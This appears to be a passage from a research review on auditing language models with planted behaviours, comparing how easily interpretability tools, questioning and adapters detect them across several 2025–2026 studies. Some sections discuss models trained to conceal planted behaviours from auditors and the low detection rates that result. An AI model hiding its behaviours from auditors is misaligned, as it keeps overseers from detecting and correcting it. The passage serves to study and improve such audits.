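*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gives strong evidence that planting a concept can make it too easy to find. In 33 models with planted behaviours or beliefs, the researchers compared activations before and after fine-tuning and translated the average difference into words. The difference at the first few word fragments of unrelated web text was often enough to reveal the subject of the fine-tuning. The traces remained readable even when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with a version from before its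 training as an assistant. Minder and colleagues argue that ordinary training, with its varied data and aims, would leave much weaker and more scattered traces.

Planting a concept can make it easier to find by questioning as well as by inspection. When AuditBench models trained on documents were made to continue raw text, the agent found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs. Raw text resembles the documents they had recently learned from, so this method may have worked by making the models reproduce them. The improvement was modest for models trained on conversations and largely disappeared when those models also had KTO training. Casper and colleagues likewise warn that trojans may be much easier to find than real faults because they create unusually strong links.

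But planting can also make a concept harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined how researchers make "model organisms", which are models with planted behaviours. One set of models had learned a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. They were trained only on one-word answers, and one of them gave no reason at all when asked to explain a decision. A test with this model would underestimate what questioning can achieve, because the planting had damaged its ability to answer.

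Wang and colleagues planted the same rules in 80 models by a gentler method, preference optimisation. The logit lens became more useful for finding the rule in the models whose general knowledge and conversation improved most. In a separate set of 19 small models, the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). These are only correlations, but they are evidence against the assumption that a more realistic model is always harder to interpret.

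The two groups also disagree about how to make planted concepts more realistic. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible. Wang and colleagues advise against adding it indiscriminately, because some models trained on such mixtures became worse at conversation and reasoned less naturally. They prefer to average the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, which weakens the planted behaviour somewhat but keeps the model closer to normal.

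A planted concept might also be harder to find because the model has been trained to conceal it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to reveal their behaviours, whereas a tank detector that learned the weather by accident had no such training. Investigations of the AuditBench models that concealed their behaviours most thoroughly, which were trained on conversations and then with KTO, had an average success rate of only 22.2% across all the tools. An accidental shortcut could be easier to find by questioning.

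An experiment by Shenoy and colleagues suggests that older concepts may be harder to report than recent ones. They usually trained the adapter first and then added a behaviour to the model. With this method, the model correctly described two AuditBench behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers. The rates fell to 8% and 10% when they started from a model that already had the behaviour and built all the adapter's training copies from it. The adapter's training could also explain the fall. Every copy had the older behaviour, but the correct descriptions used in training never mentioned it, so the adapter may have learned to leave it out.

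The closest test of natural changes is *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026). The researchers downloaded 213 fine-tuned models that other people had made for various purposes. They used 1,523 harmful prompts to measure whether each model had become safer or riskier than its original in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks. Many of these changes were probably unintended side effects.

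Yoshida and colleagues trained adapters to report the changes, including a new type that processes the original model's activations and the effects of fine-tuning separately. They then tested the adapters on models from different makers. The answer could be "safer", "unchanged" or "riskier", so random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. In categories that the adapters had not seen in training, accuracy was as follows:

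| Method | Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, without an adapter | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Probe | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Standard adapter | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| New adapter | 56.3% | 51.9% |

Asking the models directly was worse than guessing. The new adapter was the most accurate method, but on Gemma it barely beat giving the same answer every time. Accuracy slightly understates the adapter's advantage, because a constant answer can't distinguish one model from another. On a score that weights the three answers equally, the new adapter clearly beat the constant answer on Qwen (43.5 against 21.7), but only narrowly on Gemma (26.3 against 22.5), where the probe scored higher (33.1).

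These results can't be compared directly with those from AuditBench, which used a larger model and a different task, but they suggest that a method's success with planted behaviours may not carry over to side effects. Even these side effects came from recent fine-tuning of a model whose original version was available. Researchers have also found concepts that nobody planted, such as one that made Claude answer some English prompts in Russian. But no one knows how many others they missed, so there is no success rate to compare with those for planted concepts.
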